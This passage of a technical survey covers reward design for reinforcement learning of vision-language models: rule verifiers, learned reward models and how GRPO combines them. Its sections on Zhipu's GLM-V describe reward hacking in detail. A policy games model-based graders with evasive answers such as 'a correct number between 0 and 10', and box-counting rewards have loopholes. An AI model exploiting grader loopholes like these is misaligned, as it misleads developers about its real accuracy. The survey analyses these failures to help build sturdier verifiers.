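In GRPO, the effect depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose a policy gives eight answers to "How many oranges are in the bowl?" Two are correct. Three are wrong but well explained, with raw scores of 2, and the other three are wrong and badly written, with raw scores of −2.

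| Answers | Rule reward | Rule advantage | Hybrid reward | Hybrid advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.95 |
| Three wrong, well explained | 0 | −0.58 | 0.88 | +0.65 |
| Three wrong, badly written | 0 | −0.58 | 0.12 | −1.28 |

The rule lowers the probability of all six wrong answers, while the hybrid raises the probability of the three that are well explained. Because there are three, their combined advantage (1.95) slightly exceeds that of the two correct answers (1.90). Halving the learned score would reduce the advantage of these three wrong answers to about zero in this group.

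The formula also makes the absolute level of BaseReward's scores matter, although the pairwise loss leaves that level arbitrary. Adding 3 to every score on this question would not change BaseReward's preferences, but the well-explained wrong answers would then earn 0.99 and the badly written ones 0.73. A hybrid reward is one setting where the zero-centring penalty that Zhang and colleagues rejected might be worth a small loss of accuracy.

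The hybrid formula also has advantages. A wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one. When all eight answers are wrong, the rule alone gives them the same reward and the policy learns nothing, whereas the hybrid can still favour the best attempt. A correct answer that fails the exact match because of its wording can also still earn a high reward. But when all eight answers match, they all earn 1, so the policy has no signal to prefer the clearest explanation.

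On MathVista, the hybrid did better than the rule alone, so the benefits seem to have outweighed the harm in this experiment. BaseReward may give most wrong answers low scores, which would make the problem rare, but the paper doesn't report how often wrong answers earned high rewards.

### Does benchmark rank predict training value?

Whether BaseReward or R1-Reward looks better depends on the benchmark. R1-Reward leads by about nine points on Multimodal RewardBench, yet the policy trained with it was weaker than BaseReward's on seven of nine tests. BaseReward leads by about ten points on VL-RewardBench and 11 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, so a developer selecting by either of those would have made the better choice.

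Much of R1-Reward's lead comes from coding and safety, which none of the nine tests measures, but its lead in general correctness should have helped. The way GRPO uses the rewards could explain some of the mismatch. BaseReward gives each answer a score that reflects how much better it is than the others, while R1-Reward's verdicts are added up across pairs, so a narrow win can count as much as a clear one.

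There is better evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results. The VL-RewardBench paper found a correlation above 0.9 between generative judges' accuracy and their best-of-N results on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions. Li and colleagues note this finding in their October 2026 study of reward modelling without human preference labels, but they found no such relationship in their own experiments with scalar models.

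### A reward model trained on edited captions

Li and colleagues, from American universities and Scale AI, built their reward models on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. They froze the whole VLM and trained only a linear head, which has 2,048 parameters in the 2B version. The chosen answers were captions people wrote for web images, and the rejected answers were mostly altered copies of those captions. For example, a program might change "a red fence" to "a blue fence", reorder the sentences, or attach the end of another image's caption. In a small share of pairs, the rejected answer was another image's full caption.

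The head averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens from a middle layer. In the 4B version, this was 5.8 points more accurate than using the last layer on the Multimodal RewardBench categories that the team used to compare heads. The team used that labelled benchmark to help choose the layer, so the method depends partly on human labels. With the 32B version, the head scored 72.4 per cent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8 per cent for GPT-4o.

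Editing one fact keeps the author and most of the wording the same. When the team instead paired human captions with captions the policy wrote, the head scored 36 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench and picked the more hallucinated caption in every best-of-N test. It had apparently learned to recognise human writing. This strongly supports the concern about pairs whose chosen and rejected answers come from different sources, though a frozen VLM with a tiny head may be unusually vulnerable to the problem.

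The heads trained on edits performed well on the benchmarks but were of little use for choosing captions. When they selected from 16 captions by Qwen3-VL-2B or 8B, the chosen captions contained about as many invented objects as the model's default caption.

### Better selection, lower benchmark scores

The team then retrained a head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers, each with one success and one failure on the same prompt. About 70 per cent were answers to questions with known solutions. The rest were captions, which the team labelled with CHAIR, a measure of object hallucination. CHAIR compares the objects a caption names with those that people have labelled in the photograph. The version used here is

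$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that name at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

CHAIR checks only whether the objects mentioned in a caption are present in the image, and only for the 80 kinds of object labelled in the COCO photo dataset. For the photograph of the kitchen table, it counts mentioning a knife that isn't there as an error, but not calling the blue cup green.

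Choosing captions with the retrained head lowered CHAIR by 5.1 points compared with the policy's default captions, or about five fewer faulty captions in every 100. The reduction was 4.1 points on caption prompts left out of the head's training. But the head scored only 61.5 per cent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9 and 68.2 per cent for two heads trained on edits.

One 4B head is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that retraining lowered the score on every reward benchmark. It started from the edit-trained head, continued training on verified pairs, and scored 69.0 per cent on VL-RewardBench, up from 68.0. The gain could be due to chance, but it suggests that selection can improve without lowering benchmark accuracy.

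The study used CHAIR both to label the training data and to measure the result, so the head may have learned to favour cautious captions that name fewer objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the captions stayed informative. Much more improvement was also possible, since choosing captions with CHAIR itself would have brought the rate down to between 6 and 9 per cent. One policy in the study started at 44.6 per cent.

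Results on question answering were even less consistent. On MathVista and MMMU, majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers, beat the edit-trained heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On a set of hard questions where the most common answer was often wrong, the 2B head beat voting by 10.8 points and the 8B head beat it by 7.2, although the 8B head had scored higher on VL-RewardBench. Qwen3-VL without further training, scoring each answer by the probability it assigned to the wording, beat voting by 9.2 points. How much a reward model helped depended mostly on how often the policy's most common answer was correct, which a preference benchmark doesn't measure.

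A head that selects well may not be good for training. The team trained a policy with DPO on pairs of its own captions. When the retrained head's verified labels decided the pairs, the CHAIR rate fell from 44.6 to 41.4 per cent. Random pairs lowered it about as much, to 41.2 per cent, while an edit-trained head lowered it to 39.0 per cent. Some of the improvement therefore came from the training procedure rather than the labels. Skywork's MPO experiment had no random-pair control, so part of its gain on MathVista could have the same cause.

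## Checking answers by rule, and how the checks are fooled

The rule in the BaseReward experiments required an exact match with a known answer. That works for a count or an option letter, but not for a box around a cup, a line of printed text or a tap on a phone screen. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), from a team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a reward system with a different check for each kind of task, and some early versions that failed badly.

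Zhipu trained two VLMs with GRPO, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 106 billion. A verifier sets the reward for questions with a known answer. Open-ended requests have no reference answer, so a reward model scores them.

### From the marked answer to the reward

Suppose the policy sees the photograph of the kitchen table and the question "How many oranges are in the bowl?", and the reference answer is 3. The policy writes its reasoning, then a short reply with the final result between two special tokens. The system extracts the text between the tokens, "3", finds that it matches the reference answer, and returns a reward of 1.

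The released code, Zhipu AI's *VLM Reward System*, takes the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the image. A verifier can therefore catch a wrong count without processing the image, which avoids the perception errors that limit reward models. But the reward is wrong when the reference answer is wrong. If the answer key gives 4 because an annotator counted a half-hidden orange twice, every correct answer earns 0.

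Having a language model extract the final answer would let the policy write more naturally, without any markers. The team found that this worked for simple academic questions, where the answer is usually a single number, but was often inaccurate across the wider range of multimodal tasks. For example, when asked how many oranges are in a bowl, the policy might reply that the bowl holds four pieces of fruit, three of them oranges. If the language model extracts "four", a correct reply gets no reward. Some replies also looped or became extremely long, and the extracting model could not handle them.

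Many earlier projects had the policy mark its answer with LaTeX's boxed command, which encloses the answer in curly braces. The team found this hard to parse when the answer was a complex function call, as in some screen tasks. Dedicated tokens avoid the problem because they don't occur in ordinary answers.

The policy learns this format during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning starts. The team advises against teaching it later, because frequent format errors mix two signals in the reward and can destabilise training. Long reasoning causes a similar problem. A policy that reaches the length limit before answering would earn 0 even if its reasoning so far was sound, so the system inserts the end-of-reasoning token to make it answer.

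The team also rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank questions. A policy that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so about two lucky guesses in a GRPO group of eight answers would earn full marks, and training would reinforce whatever reasoning came before them.

Open-ended replies go through different checks. They earn a minimal reward if they contain the answer markers, and a low one if they mix Chinese and English extensively or repeat large blocks of text. A text-based reward model also scores them for fluency and following the instructions, though it would miss hallucinations if it doesn't receive the image.

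### A different rule for each task

The table gives the main rules. The judge is a language model that compares the policy's answer with the reference.

| Task | How the system checks the answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers must agree within a tolerance. Other answers need an exact match or the judge's approval. |
| Physics and chemistry | As for mathematics, but the judge decides when the answer has units. |
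| Charts | Numbers as for mathematics, except years. Text needs an exact match or the judge's approval. |
| Reading text in images | Edit distance |
| General and spatial questions | Exact match first, then the judge if that fails |
| Long documents, and guessing where a photograph was taken | The judge compares meanings. |
| Locating objects | Overlap between predicted and true boxes |
| Screen tasks | The right action and box overlap, box overlap alone, or a match with a known answer |
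| Video | Exact match, or the judge compares meanings |

For mathematics, the system compares numbers with SymPy, a Python library for algebra that can recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Years on charts need an exception because a relative tolerance is too loose for them. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, 2010 would count as correct when the chart shows 2024.

The same answer and reference should sometimes earn different rewards depending on the task. "43.0" is correct for a sum that comes to 43, but it is a misreading of a receipt printed with "43", because it adds a decimal point and a zero.

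### Partial credit for misread text

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The system divides it by the length of the longer string:

$$R = 1 - \frac{d(a, g)}{\max(|a|, |g|)}$$

Here $a$ is the policy's answer, $g$ is the actual text, and $d$ is the edit distance between them. Suppose a receipt reads "Total 43" (eight characters, including the space) and the policy reads "Total 48". One character in eight is wrong, so the reward is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If the text is only "43" and the policy reads "43.0", the answer has two inserted characters out of four, so the reward is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

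*POCA* (2026), a project on generating images that contain text, uses the same formula because an all-or-nothing score gives partly correct text no credit. With long passages, every transcription in a GRPO group may contain a mistake, and exact-match scoring would then give them all 0.

Every character counts equally, though, so "Totel 43", which only misspells a word, earns the same 0.875 as "Total 48", which gets the bill wrong. Partial credit can also make less difference than it seems, because standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If seven answers are perfect and the eighth earns 0.875, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had earned 0.

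### Boxes, taps and video

To check a box, the system uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of both boxes together}}$$

According to the *GLM-V* code repository, the models give box corners on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. Suppose the true box around the blue cup is 100 units wide and 200 high, and the policy draws a box of the same size 20 units too far right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 square units and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.7.

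The reward is the number of boxes with an IoU above the threshold divided by the total number of boxes. If the policy has to locate three oranges and a cup, and its boxes have IoUs of 0.90, 0.80, 0.67 and 0.30, a threshold of 0.5 gives a reward of 3/4 = 0.75. Once a box passes the threshold, fitting it more tightly doesn't increase the reward.

The published formula doesn't specify whether the total counts true boxes or predicted boxes, and either version leaves a loophole. If it counts true boxes, the policy could draw dozens of boxes with no penalty for the wrong ones. If it counts predicted boxes, the policy could box only the easiest orange and get a reward of 1. Penalizing both missed and surplus boxes would close both loopholes.

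When a screen task asks for the next action, the reward also checks the type of action. To press "Send" in a messaging app, the policy has to choose a tap instead of a scroll and place it on the button.

For video, the team avoids tasks that are hard to check, such as open-ended description. It gives finding when an event happens as an example of a suitable task. Other video questions may still need the judge. If the reference is "an orange rolls off the table" and the policy answers "the orange falls to the floor", an exact-match check rejects the answer, but a judge can recognise that both describe the same event.

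### "A correct number between 0 and 10"

A model-based grader that accepts different wordings of a correct answer can also accept an answer that avoids the question. In pilot experiments with a poorly designed verifier, the policy began giving such answers after more than 500 training iterations. It answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some model-based graders gave these answers high rewards.

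Neither answer contradicts the reference. If the reference is 3, the phrase "a correct number between 0 and 10" fits it, so a grader that checks only for consistency has no basis for rejecting it. An exact match would have rejected the phrase, but a system that falls back on a judge when the match fails would then send it to the judge.

The trick raises a policy's reward whenever it fools the grader more often than the policy counts correctly. A policy that counts correctly 60 per cent of the time would score higher by using a phrase that fools the grader 70 per cent of the time, and the same phrase fits almost any question about a small number of objects. GRPO reinforces the trick most on hard questions. If seven answers in a group miscount and score 0 while the evasive one scores 1, the evasive answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

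For counting, a better rule would accept the marked text only if it converts to a single number. The released code includes a separate counting verifier, which may be a response to this problem. However, the *GLM-V* repository still lists counting accuracy among the models' weaknesses.

### Science scores fall after step 150

In another run, the damage spread to tasks whose own verifier was sound. The team had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics, but not the verifiers for two other groups, single-image and multi-image questions. On single-image questions, the policy changed its outputs in ways that raised the reward without improving accuracy. On multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier.

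After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped growing and the overall multimodal benchmark score declined. Scores on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D (a test on science diagrams) dropped sharply.

The team calls the single-image problem reward noise, but purely random errors couldn't have produced it. Suppose a verifier accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $g$ of right ones, whatever their wording. A policy with accuracy $a$ then earns an average of

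$$a(1 - g) + (1 - a)f = f + a(1 - f - g).$$

If a verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, raising accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.58. The signal is weaker than with a perfect verifier, but the reward still rises only when accuracy does. If the reward rose and accuracy did not, the verifier's mistakes must have depended on how the policy wrote its answers, and the policy learned to exploit them.

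It's less clear why bad verifiers for general image questions would hurt mathematics. The model uses the same weights for every task, so what it learns on one can affect the others. In a separate experiment with the 9B model, training on science and mathematics alone also improved object location, screen tasks and general questions. Bad habits may transfer the same way, so a policy rewarded for vague answers to questions about several images might start giving vague answers to mathematics questions, where a sound verifier gives them 0.

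The training recipe may also have made reward hacking easier. The team removed GRPO's penalty on drift from the starting model because it noticeably limited what the policy could learn. Without that penalty, preventing reward hacking depends more on the verifiers.

The team's conclusion that any weak verifier can collapse the whole training process goes further than its evidence. The run had two weak verifiers at once, and the team doesn't compare it with a run that fixes only those two. It also found other causes of collapse, including poor fine-tuning data and an extra loss meant to encourage varied output. Some earlier studies had reported benefits from random rewards. Still, rewards and accuracy clearly diverged on the weakly checked tasks, and a developer who watched only the average reward might have noticed the problem too late.

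### Testing the verifiers before the policy does

The team's main remedy is to give each domain its own module, with its own rules, judge prompts and settings. The modules share code for common steps such as extracting the marked answer. The team also recommends unit tests for each module, which run the verifier on sample answers and compare its output with the correct reward. For the question about oranges, with a reference of 3, a developer might write these:

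| Marked answer | Correct reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| three | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 |
| a correct number between 0 and 10 | 0 |

Most developers would think of the first three, but the last is obvious only after a policy has exploited it. The team therefore suggests basing the tests on the kinds of answers each domain produces and refining the rules as tests fail.

Rules that don't use a judge need testing too. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that converts documents to text, describes testing every reward term on constructed answers before training. The formatting checks measure only how much of the page's formatting the output reproduces, so adding styles to every line would raise the score. The developers added a penalty to prevent this.

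Before full training, the Zhipu team runs a short reinforcement learning experiment in each domain to check the data and see how much the model can improve. These pilots can also expose a weak verifier if they run long enough. The counting trick took more than 500 iterations to appear, so a pilot of 200 would have missed it. A pilot in one domain also can't show whether the shortcuts a model learns there will damage its performance in another.

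In describing the reward system, the team gives no error rates for the verifiers and doesn't measure how much the modules or unit tests helped. Reinforcement learning raised GLM-4.5V's benchmark scores by up to 10.6 per cent, but that figure reflects the whole training stage, including its data and sampling methods. A developer could measure a verifier directly by having people mark a few hundred answers from late in training, when the policy has had time to find shortcuts, and counting how often the verifier's marks differ from theirs. Even a verifier with no errors would check only the final answer, and the team acknowledges that its models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning.

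### What later Zhipu models changed

GLM-4.6V, the next general model in the series, seems to have kept the approach. The *GLM-4.6V* model card refers readers to the same 2025 paper, and VentureBeat reports that the model's training used task-specific verifiers and favored verifiable rewards over human feedback.

Zhipu used more detailed rules to train its document-reading model. *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (Duan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 0.9-billion-parameter model with GRPO and the rewards in this table.

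| Task | Main reward | Additional checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Edit distance | Penalty for repetition |
| Formulas | CDM, which compares formulas as they look on the page | Valid structure |
| Tables | TEDS, which compares tables as trees of rows and cells | Closed tags, readable structure |
| Extracting fields, such as the total on a receipt | F1 over the fields | Valid JSON, penalties for missing or duplicate fields |

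Scoring by field penalizes small misreadings that edit distance barely registers. Suppose a receipt has two fields, the shop's name and the total, and the model reads only the total wrong, as 48 instead of 43. If fields must match exactly, one of the two is wrong and F1 is 0.5, whereas a score based on edit distance over the line "Total 43" would still be 0.875.

*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a paper on a rival document model, explains that TEDS can mark down a formula in a table cell because its code differs from the reference answer's, even when the two look identical on the page.

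GLM-OCR scores 94.6 on OmniDocBench, a document benchmark, the highest score in Duan and colleagues' comparison. The score is the average of its edit-distance, CDM and TEDS results, the same three measures that served as rewards. Training on the benchmark's own measures is a reasonable way to improve document reading, but a model can score high and still make errors that those measures penalize too lightly, such as a single wrong digit in a price.

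*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) describes a larger system with more than 30 task categories. The reward code now runs separately from the training code and can combine several verifiers for one task. Rule-based checks run locally, while model judges run in parallel through an API. Each sample is also labeled by data source, so developers can track the reward for each source. In the run that went wrong after step 150, this breakdown could have shown the multi-image reward rising while science stalled. Developers would still need an independent accuracy test to tell reward hacking from real progress.

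The 2025 team had reported that reinforcement learning left untrained skills largely intact, but the GLM-5V-Turbo developers found that skills missing from the training mix sometimes declined, especially those least related to the trained tasks. Dropping a task because its verifier is weak can therefore avoid reward hacking but weaken the skill involved. The developers suggest training on a related task that is easier to check. For example, learning to write code for an interface from a single request can support more complex coding over several turns.

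## Combining rules and learned rewards in reasoning models

Training one VLM to count oranges and describe a kitchen requires a verifier for the count and a reward model for the description. Verifiers usually give scores of 0 or 1, while Skywork-VL Reward has given two correct solutions scores of 5.86 and −15.5. Learned scores are also noisier and take more computation. Comparing two numbers takes almost none, whereas ByteDance Seed used 24,000 GPU hours to train the reward model for Seed1.5-VL, in addition to 60,000 for reinforcement learning.

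ByteDance and Xiaomi send each prompt to either a rule-based reward or a learned one. Skywork AI has added the two together, and Kuaishou and the Shanghai AI Laboratory train in stages. Some developers also give the judge a reference answer.

### Sending each prompt to one reward

ByteDance sorts its prompts into general and verifiable ones, then shuffles them together, so each training batch contains both. A verifier scores responses to the verifiable prompts, and the reward model scores responses to the general ones.

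The verifiable set draws on more than a million science and mathematics problems with images. ByteDance removed problems that a model could answer from the text alone or from the text and a caption, so that training wouldn't reward ignoring the picture. It then sampled 16 answers to each remaining problem and kept the problems that the model got right at least once but no more than 75 per cent of the time. Other verifiable tasks include marking objects with boxes, more than 20,000 visual puzzles, and a game in which the model boxes the differences between two pictures.

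On general prompts, the reward model receives only the final solution, not the reasoning before it. ByteDance designed it this way so the policy could explore different ways of thinking. The policy also can't raise its reward by writing reasoning in a style the reward model scores highly. But if the reasoning misreads the picture and the final description is still right, the reward model can't detect the error.

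Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a router that picks a reward function by task type. Rules cover mathematics, counting, locating objects and finding when an event happens in a video. For boxes, Xiaomi uses generalised intersection over union (GIoU), which subtracts a penalty for empty space from the ordinary overlap score:

$$\text{GIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{|C| - |A \cup B|}{|C|}$$

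$A$ and $B$ are the predicted and true boxes, and $C$ is the smallest box that contains both. Suppose the true box around the blue cup is 100 units wide and 200 high. A predicted box of the same size that starts 150 units too far right doesn't overlap the true box, so its IoU is 0 and its GIoU is −0.2. If it starts 400 units too far right, its IoU is still 0 but its GIoU is −0.6. This difference lets GRPO favour the nearer box, whereas a reward based on a simple overlap threshold would score both the same.

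Open-ended prompts go to one of two scalar reward models. The text-only one starts from Xiaomi's language model and the multimodal one from MiMo-VL. Xiaomi calls this part of training reinforcement learning from human feedback, but an unnamed "advanced VLM" ranked the answers used to train the reward models. Xiaomi trained the reward models and the policy on the same prompts to make reward hacking less likely. A reward model is probably most reliable on prompts like those it was trained on, though the policy's answers will still change as it learns.

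### Equal ranges, unequal influence

Both companies put every reward on a scale from 0 to 1. ByteDance needs this because a single value model predicts both kinds of reward for its version of PPO. If raw scores of −15 and 6 were mixed in a batch with zeros and ones, the errors on the raw scores would dominate the value model's training.

However, a shared range doesn't give the two rewards equal influence. If the policy answers a counting question correctly half the time, a correct count has an advantage of about 0.5 under PPO. If the judge scores a kitchen description 0.55 when the value model predicted 0.50, the advantage is 0.05, so the correct count has ten times as much weight in the policy update.

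GRPO, which Xiaomi uses, has the opposite problem, because its rescaling within each group magnifies small differences. If four descriptions score 0.50 and four score 0.52, their advantages are −1 and +1. When the judge's scores are only accurate to within a few hundredths, the policy is learning from noise. GRPO's rescaling also cancels any linear change to the rewards, so scaling them to between 0 and 1 may matter less for MiMo-VL than for Seed1.5-VL.

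ByteDance partly avoids near-ties by filtering its prompts. It samples several answers to each general prompt and drops the prompt if the best reward is barely above the average. Early in training, it also cuts back on prompts where the reward and the drift from the starting model both rise quickly, which it treats as a sign that the prompts are easy. The same pattern could mean that the policy has learned a shortcut, in which case cutting back would also help.

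General prompts also have a penalty on drift, with a coefficient of 0.00001, to limit reward hacking. Verifiable prompts don't, which leaves the policy freer to explore. The penalty is very small. If it is summed over tokens as usual, an average drift of 0.1 per token over a 5,000-token response would produce a penalty of only 0.005. ByteDance doesn't report results without it, so the filters may do more than the penalty to limit reward hacking.

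### Giving the judge a reference answer

A model can judge a response more easily when it has a good answer to compare it with. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a text-only model, describes using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score each response against a reference answer, which avoids rejecting correct answers because of their wording. When there is no reference, a reward model trained on human preferences gives the response a single score.

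For questions about images, a reference answer can also supply visual facts that the judge might miss. If the reference describes a gas hob and the policy's answer describes an electric one, the judge can detect the conflict from the text alone. But if the policy's answer correctly mentions a blue cup that the reference leaves out, the judge may mark it as a hallucination.

ByteDance's reference is either the known answer or the best of several answers from an earlier version of the model. ByteDance's reward model compares two answers, so presumably one is the reference and the reward is the probability that the new answer is better. This takes far fewer comparisons than R1-Reward needed to rank every pair. The reward would become less informative as the policy improved, since most new answers would beat an old reference with a probability close to 1, and ByteDance would then need new references.

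Alibaba also combines rules with model judges for its vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a general reinforcement learning stage in which rules score tasks with verifiable answers, and either Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or Qwen3 scores open-ended ones. The tasks include captioning, reading documents, locating objects and telling the time from a clock. Qwen3 accepts only text, so it can assess a statement about an image only from the text in its prompt.

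The Qwen3-VL developers say that well-defined rules reduce reward hacking. They also found general reinforcement learning inefficient for correcting rare faults. If a fault appears in one answer in 200 and the policy generates eight answers to each prompt, only about 4 per cent of prompts will produce an example to learn from.

### Adding the rewards together

For the GRPO stage of R1V2, Skywork AI gave each answer the sum of three rewards:

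$$r = r_{\text{rule}} + r_\theta + r_{\text{format}}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the score from Skywork-VL Reward. Skywork added this score to limit the "alignment tax", a loss of ability that can follow preference training. The sum lets the learned score distinguish between two correct answers, whereas the hybrid that Zhang and colleagues tested with BaseReward uses the learned score only when the answer fails the rule.

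The result depends heavily on the scale of $r_\theta$, which *Skywork R1V2* doesn't give. The table uses the published scores for the two correct solutions to the sector problem and an invented score of 4 for a tidy wrong solution. It leaves out the format reward, which would be the same for all three.

| Solution | Rule | Learned score | Sum with the raw score | Sum with the score squeezed between 0 and 1 |
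|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and tidy | 1 | 5.86 | 6.86 | 1.997 |
| Correct but rambling | 1 | −15.5 | −14.5 | 1.000 |
| Wrong but tidy | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.982 |

With raw scores, the wrong solution beats the rambling correct one by 18.5 points. If the scores first pass through a sigmoid function, a correct answer always beats a wrong one in the same format, though here only by 0.018.

R1V2's training also ran short of useful examples. GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, and the share of samples with a non-zero advantage fell from about 60 per cent to under 40 per cent. This is surprising because a learned score should differ at least slightly between any two answers, even if both are correct. Perhaps Skywork rounded the learned scores or counted only differences in the rule reward, but it doesn't explain this in the report.

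To fix the shortage, Skywork stored samples with non-zero advantages and reused them, favouring those with the largest advantages. This kept the share of useful samples above 60 per cent and made training more efficient, but final accuracy barely changed. MMMU rose from 73.4 to 73.6 per cent and MathVista stayed at 74.0.

The next model in the series has no learned preference score in its reinforcement learning reward. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the reward as

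$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}.$$

The accuracy reward is 1 if either a rule or a language model accepts the final answer. This helps with correct answers in unusual wording, but it also rewards any wrong answer that either one accepts by mistake. Zhipu's trouble with "a correct number between 0 and 10" illustrates this risk. R1V3's 15,000 training problems limit it because they are all school mathematics questions with multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank answers.

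Once every answer in a group follows the format, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the shared 0.2 and divides out the 0.8, leaving the same advantages as a plain reward of 0 or 1.

Skywork still used Skywork-VL Reward in R1V3, along with GPT-4o, to remove rambling and overlong examples from the data that taught R1V3 to reason before reinforcement learning began. The reward model is well suited to this filtering because it has given lower scores to solutions with too many "waits". Skywork doesn't compare R1V3 with a version trained on the summed reward, so there is no evidence on whether dropping the learned score helped.

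### Training in stages

A developer can also use the two signals at different times. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners trained *InternVL3.5* (2025) first with MPO on existing preference pairs, then with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how much the probability of a whole answer can change instead of treating each token separately. The first stage takes less compute because the policy doesn't generate new answers during training, and the second lets it learn from its current mistakes.

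R1V2 followed a similar order, with MPO before GRPO, and its developers found that accuracy could fall if the MPO stage ran too long. They tested several thresholds for the preference data. With a threshold of 10, accuracy on MMMU peaked at 73.6 per cent after 750 iterations and fell to 68.9 by iteration 2,420. Skywork links the fall to reward hacking. A threshold of 15 gave 72.6 per cent after 420 iterations, too few to show whether a stricter threshold would have prevented the later fall.

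The report doesn't specify what the threshold measures. If it is the minimum gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, even a threshold of 15 wouldn't remove every doubtful pair. The two correct solutions to the sector problem are 21 points apart, so they would be kept as a preference pair that teaches mostly style.

Kuaishou uses more stages. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by MPO on prompts from 250,000 open-source, 150,000 text-only and 26,000 human-annotated samples. Kuaishou sampled several answers from Keye-VL-1.5 and used reward model scores and human annotations to form preference pairs. The model then learned long reasoning from examples and went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, the first for reasoning and the second for instruction following, format, human preferences and the use of retrieved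 documents. In the second round, the reward came from a rule, a judge with a reference answer or a learned model, depending on the task.

Kuaishou's reward model compares two answers. It can output a judgment directly or first assess each answer on nine dimensions, including correctness, relevance and redundancy, so a developer can use written reasoning only where it seems worthwhile. The training data includes R1-Reward's pairs, MMPR and hand-labelled answers from an earlier Keye-VL. Kuaishou then trained the model on pairs in which the better answer was the shorter one, presumably to counter a preference for longer answers.

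Kuaishou also checked reasoning before reinforcement learning started. When it prepared the long-reasoning examples that the policy starts from, it used a VLM to evaluate both the final answer and the individual steps. It kept the best examples, had people review the middling ones, and discarded the worst. This catches some faulty reasoning that a reward based on the final answer would miss, but it doesn't check what the policy generates later.

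When problems are hard, GRPO-style training may have only wrong answers to compare. Kuaishou addresses this by adding hints step by step, which should let at least some attempts succeed. Skywork instead tried moving R1V3 from ordinary problems to competition problems. The reward on the competition problems kept rising, but accuracy on the ordinary ones fell significantly.

Training on mathematics alone also skewed R1V3's knowledge. Skywork corrected this with a final training stage that used 10,000 examples from 20 subjects and updated only the projector. Accuracy on MMMU rose from 74.5 to 76.0 per cent. Updating the language model as well lowered it to 73.2, and updating all three parts of the model lowered it to 69.7. So a late stage can repair the side effects of training with a narrow reward, but it can also undo the reasoning learned from that reward.

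### Long reasoning and short visual answers

Xiaomi found that reinforcement learning made responses longer for reasoning questions, such as geometry problems, and shorter for counting and location questions, such as "How many oranges are in the bowl?" Training on these tasks together made it hard to match the policy's performance when trained on only one of them. Xiaomi suspects that the opposing changes in length caused this, but it also mentions differences in difficulty and the risk of reward hacking. It gives no scores for the separately trained policies, so the size of the loss is unknown.

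Mixed training still helped with most of the tasks it covered. The table shows MiMo-VL's scores before and after it.

| Test | Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse, vision only | mathematics from figures | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| OlympiadBench | competition problems | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| CountBench | counting | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| PixmoCount | counting | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| RefCOCO | locating objects | 85.7 | 89.6 |
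| Charades-STA | timing events in video | 38.5 | 50.0 |
| OCRBench | reading text | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| Video-MMMU | learning from video | 53.1 | 43.3 |

Under the interference Xiaomi describes, the model still improves, but less than it would with separate training. Its Video-MMMU score, however, falls by almost ten points, far more than any other score in Xiaomi's general tests, and Xiaomi doesn't explain the drop in its report.

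The learned reward seems to have modestly improved how much people might like the answers. In Xiaomi's own test, which used real users' prompts and GPT-4o as judge, mixed training raised MiMo-VL's Elo rating by a little over 22 points, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons against the earlier version.

Seed1.5-VL can answer with or without long reasoning, which allows a more direct comparison.

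| Test | Skill | With long reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | college-level questions | 77.9 | 73.6 |
| OlympiadBench | competition problems | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| InfographicVQA | infographics | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| CountBench | counting | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| LVIS-MG | locating several objects | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| TextVQA | reading text | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| SUN-RGBD | boxing objects in 3D | 32.0 | 33.5 |

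Long reasoning helps most with problems that need several steps and slightly hurts reading text and precise localization. It can't add detail that the vision encoder missed, and it may give the model more chances to abandon a correct first interpretation. But the same weights produce both columns of the table, so the table doesn't show that training on long reasoning damaged perception. ByteDance reports that training only on long responses significantly improved the short ones too.

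Skywork compared hallucination rates under three methods of training R1V2, including supervised fine-tuning, which it did not use to train the final model. All figures are percentages.

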